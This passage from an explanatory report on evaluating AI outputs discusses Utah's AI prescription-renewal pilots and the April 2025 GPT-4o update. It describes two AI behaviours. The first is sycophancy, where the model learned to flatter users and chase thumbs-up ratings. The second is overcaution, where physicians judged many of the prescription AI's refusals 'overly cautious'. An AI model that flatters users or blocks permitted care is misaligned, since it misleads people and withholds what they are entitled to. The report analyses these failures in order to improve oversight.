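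Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent by a consumer advocacy group before the acne pilot began, objects to the whole approach, warning that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The warning has some merit. If the AI makes a particular mistake five times in a month, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one instance. Over three months the chance is 79%, but by then 15 patients have had the wrong treatment. This may be acceptable for acne cream, particularly since physicians also see every reported side effect, but it wouldn't be for blood thinners. The medicine company should also decide in advance when to return to full review, such as after a single dangerous answer in the random sample or when a new version of the assistant is introduced.

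### When a second opinion can only help

In a Utah pilot that began earlier, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and physicians still check every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

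The 97% is hard to interpret because a case got a second opinion only if the first physician had objected, so the second opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. The first physician objected to 9% of renewals, and the second overruled the objections to about 6%. If equally strict second physicians had reviewed every case, they would also have objected to about 9% of renewals, including about 6% that the first physician had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only about 85%.

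The true quality of the AI's decisions may lie anywhere in this range or outside it, since physicians can agree on a mistake. The medicine company can avoid the problem by having two pharmacists grade every answer in the random share and sending every disagreement to a third, whichever way the first two voted.

The severity of disagreements matters as much as their frequency. After about three months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the medical risk of each case in which its AI and a physician disagreed, and had rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate".

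Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions. Physicians called 31% of its referrals for clinical reasons "overly cautious." Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but the company would be wise to check first whether the looser rule would also approve some of the 69% of referrals that physicians thought were right.

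### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike pharmacists who disagree about the same question, the evaluators of OpenAI's spring 2025 update to GPT-4o were answering different questions. The company used prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests. Experienced model designers also talked with the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, the company gave the update to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they used the product.

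As the first section described, the tests and the users' reactions were favourable, but some expert testers had doubts, mostly about the model's tone and style. None explicitly reported *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but its release checks did not include a test for it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It chose to release the update, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

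Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the decision to researchers' learned habit of trusting what they can measure. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals, most of them numbers. A tester's vague complaint is easy to discount when so many numbers are favourable.

But many of those numbers had no bearing on the complaint. A mathematics test, for example, can't detect flattery. The users' approval was weak evidence because the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the trial then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will probably do well on that measure whether or not it has become more useful. The testers were the only evaluators who looked at how the model behaved and hadn't supplied the ratings it learned from.

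Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. If he is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having other people rate some of the answers.

When evaluators conflict, a developer should therefore ask which of them could have noticed the problem, instead of just counting votes. At the medicine company, a pharmacist's warning about a drug interaction should outweigh the approval of 50 patients who couldn't have known about it. Likewise, a pharmacist who finds an answer clear is poorly placed to overrule patients who say they can't follow it.

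The case doesn't show that expert testers are usually right, since it became public because the release went wrong. When testers feel uneasy and nothing bad happens, the company has no reason to report it, and if it cancels a release on a hunch, nobody learns whether the hunch was right. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and about 27 of the 90 harmless ones. They would raise 35 warnings, of which 8 (23%) would be justified, and someone who had heard of only one famous example among those 8 wouldn't know about the 27 false alarms.

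A warning that is right 23% of the time can still be worth acting on. If a delay would let the company find the fault, and a harmful release would do more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a delay, it is better to delay after every warning. The delay needn't be long. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, worked out what the examples had in common and written a test for it.

OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The company will again depend on someone noticing that the model feels off to catch faults that nobody has identified yet.

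### Choosing evaluators by output, stakes and budget

The table lists suggested ways to divide the work for different kinds of output. A small budget covers one check of about 100 answers, which would cost the medicine company $5,000. A larger budget covers expert verdicts every month.

| Output | Stakes | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, code or formal proof | Low | Use an answer match, test suite or proof checker alone | Have an expert review the reference answers or tests once |
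| Number, code or formal proof | High | Have an expert check the tests or the formal statement before relying on the program | Also have experts review a random share of the outputs that pass |
| Specialist advice | Low | Use a model judge with reference answers, and check it once against experts | Combine the judge's average with expert verdicts on a random share every month |
| Specialist advice | High | Limit the AI to questions for which experts have approved the possible answers, and refer the rest to a person | Start with expert approval of every answer, then move to high-stakes questions, disagreements, new topics and a random share |
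| Long report or other professional work | Low | Use a model judge with a rubric that an expert has written | Add expert grading of a sample to find errors that the rubric misses |
| Long report or other professional work | High | Have one expert check every report before anyone acts on it | Have two experts grade each report independently, and a third settle their disagreements |
| Suggestion or matter of taste | Low | Use user ratings | Survey a random sample of users, including those who never click |
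| Personal advice or emotional support | High | Have experts read a random share of conversations, including some that users rated highly | Also have experts test each update, and investigate their objections before release |
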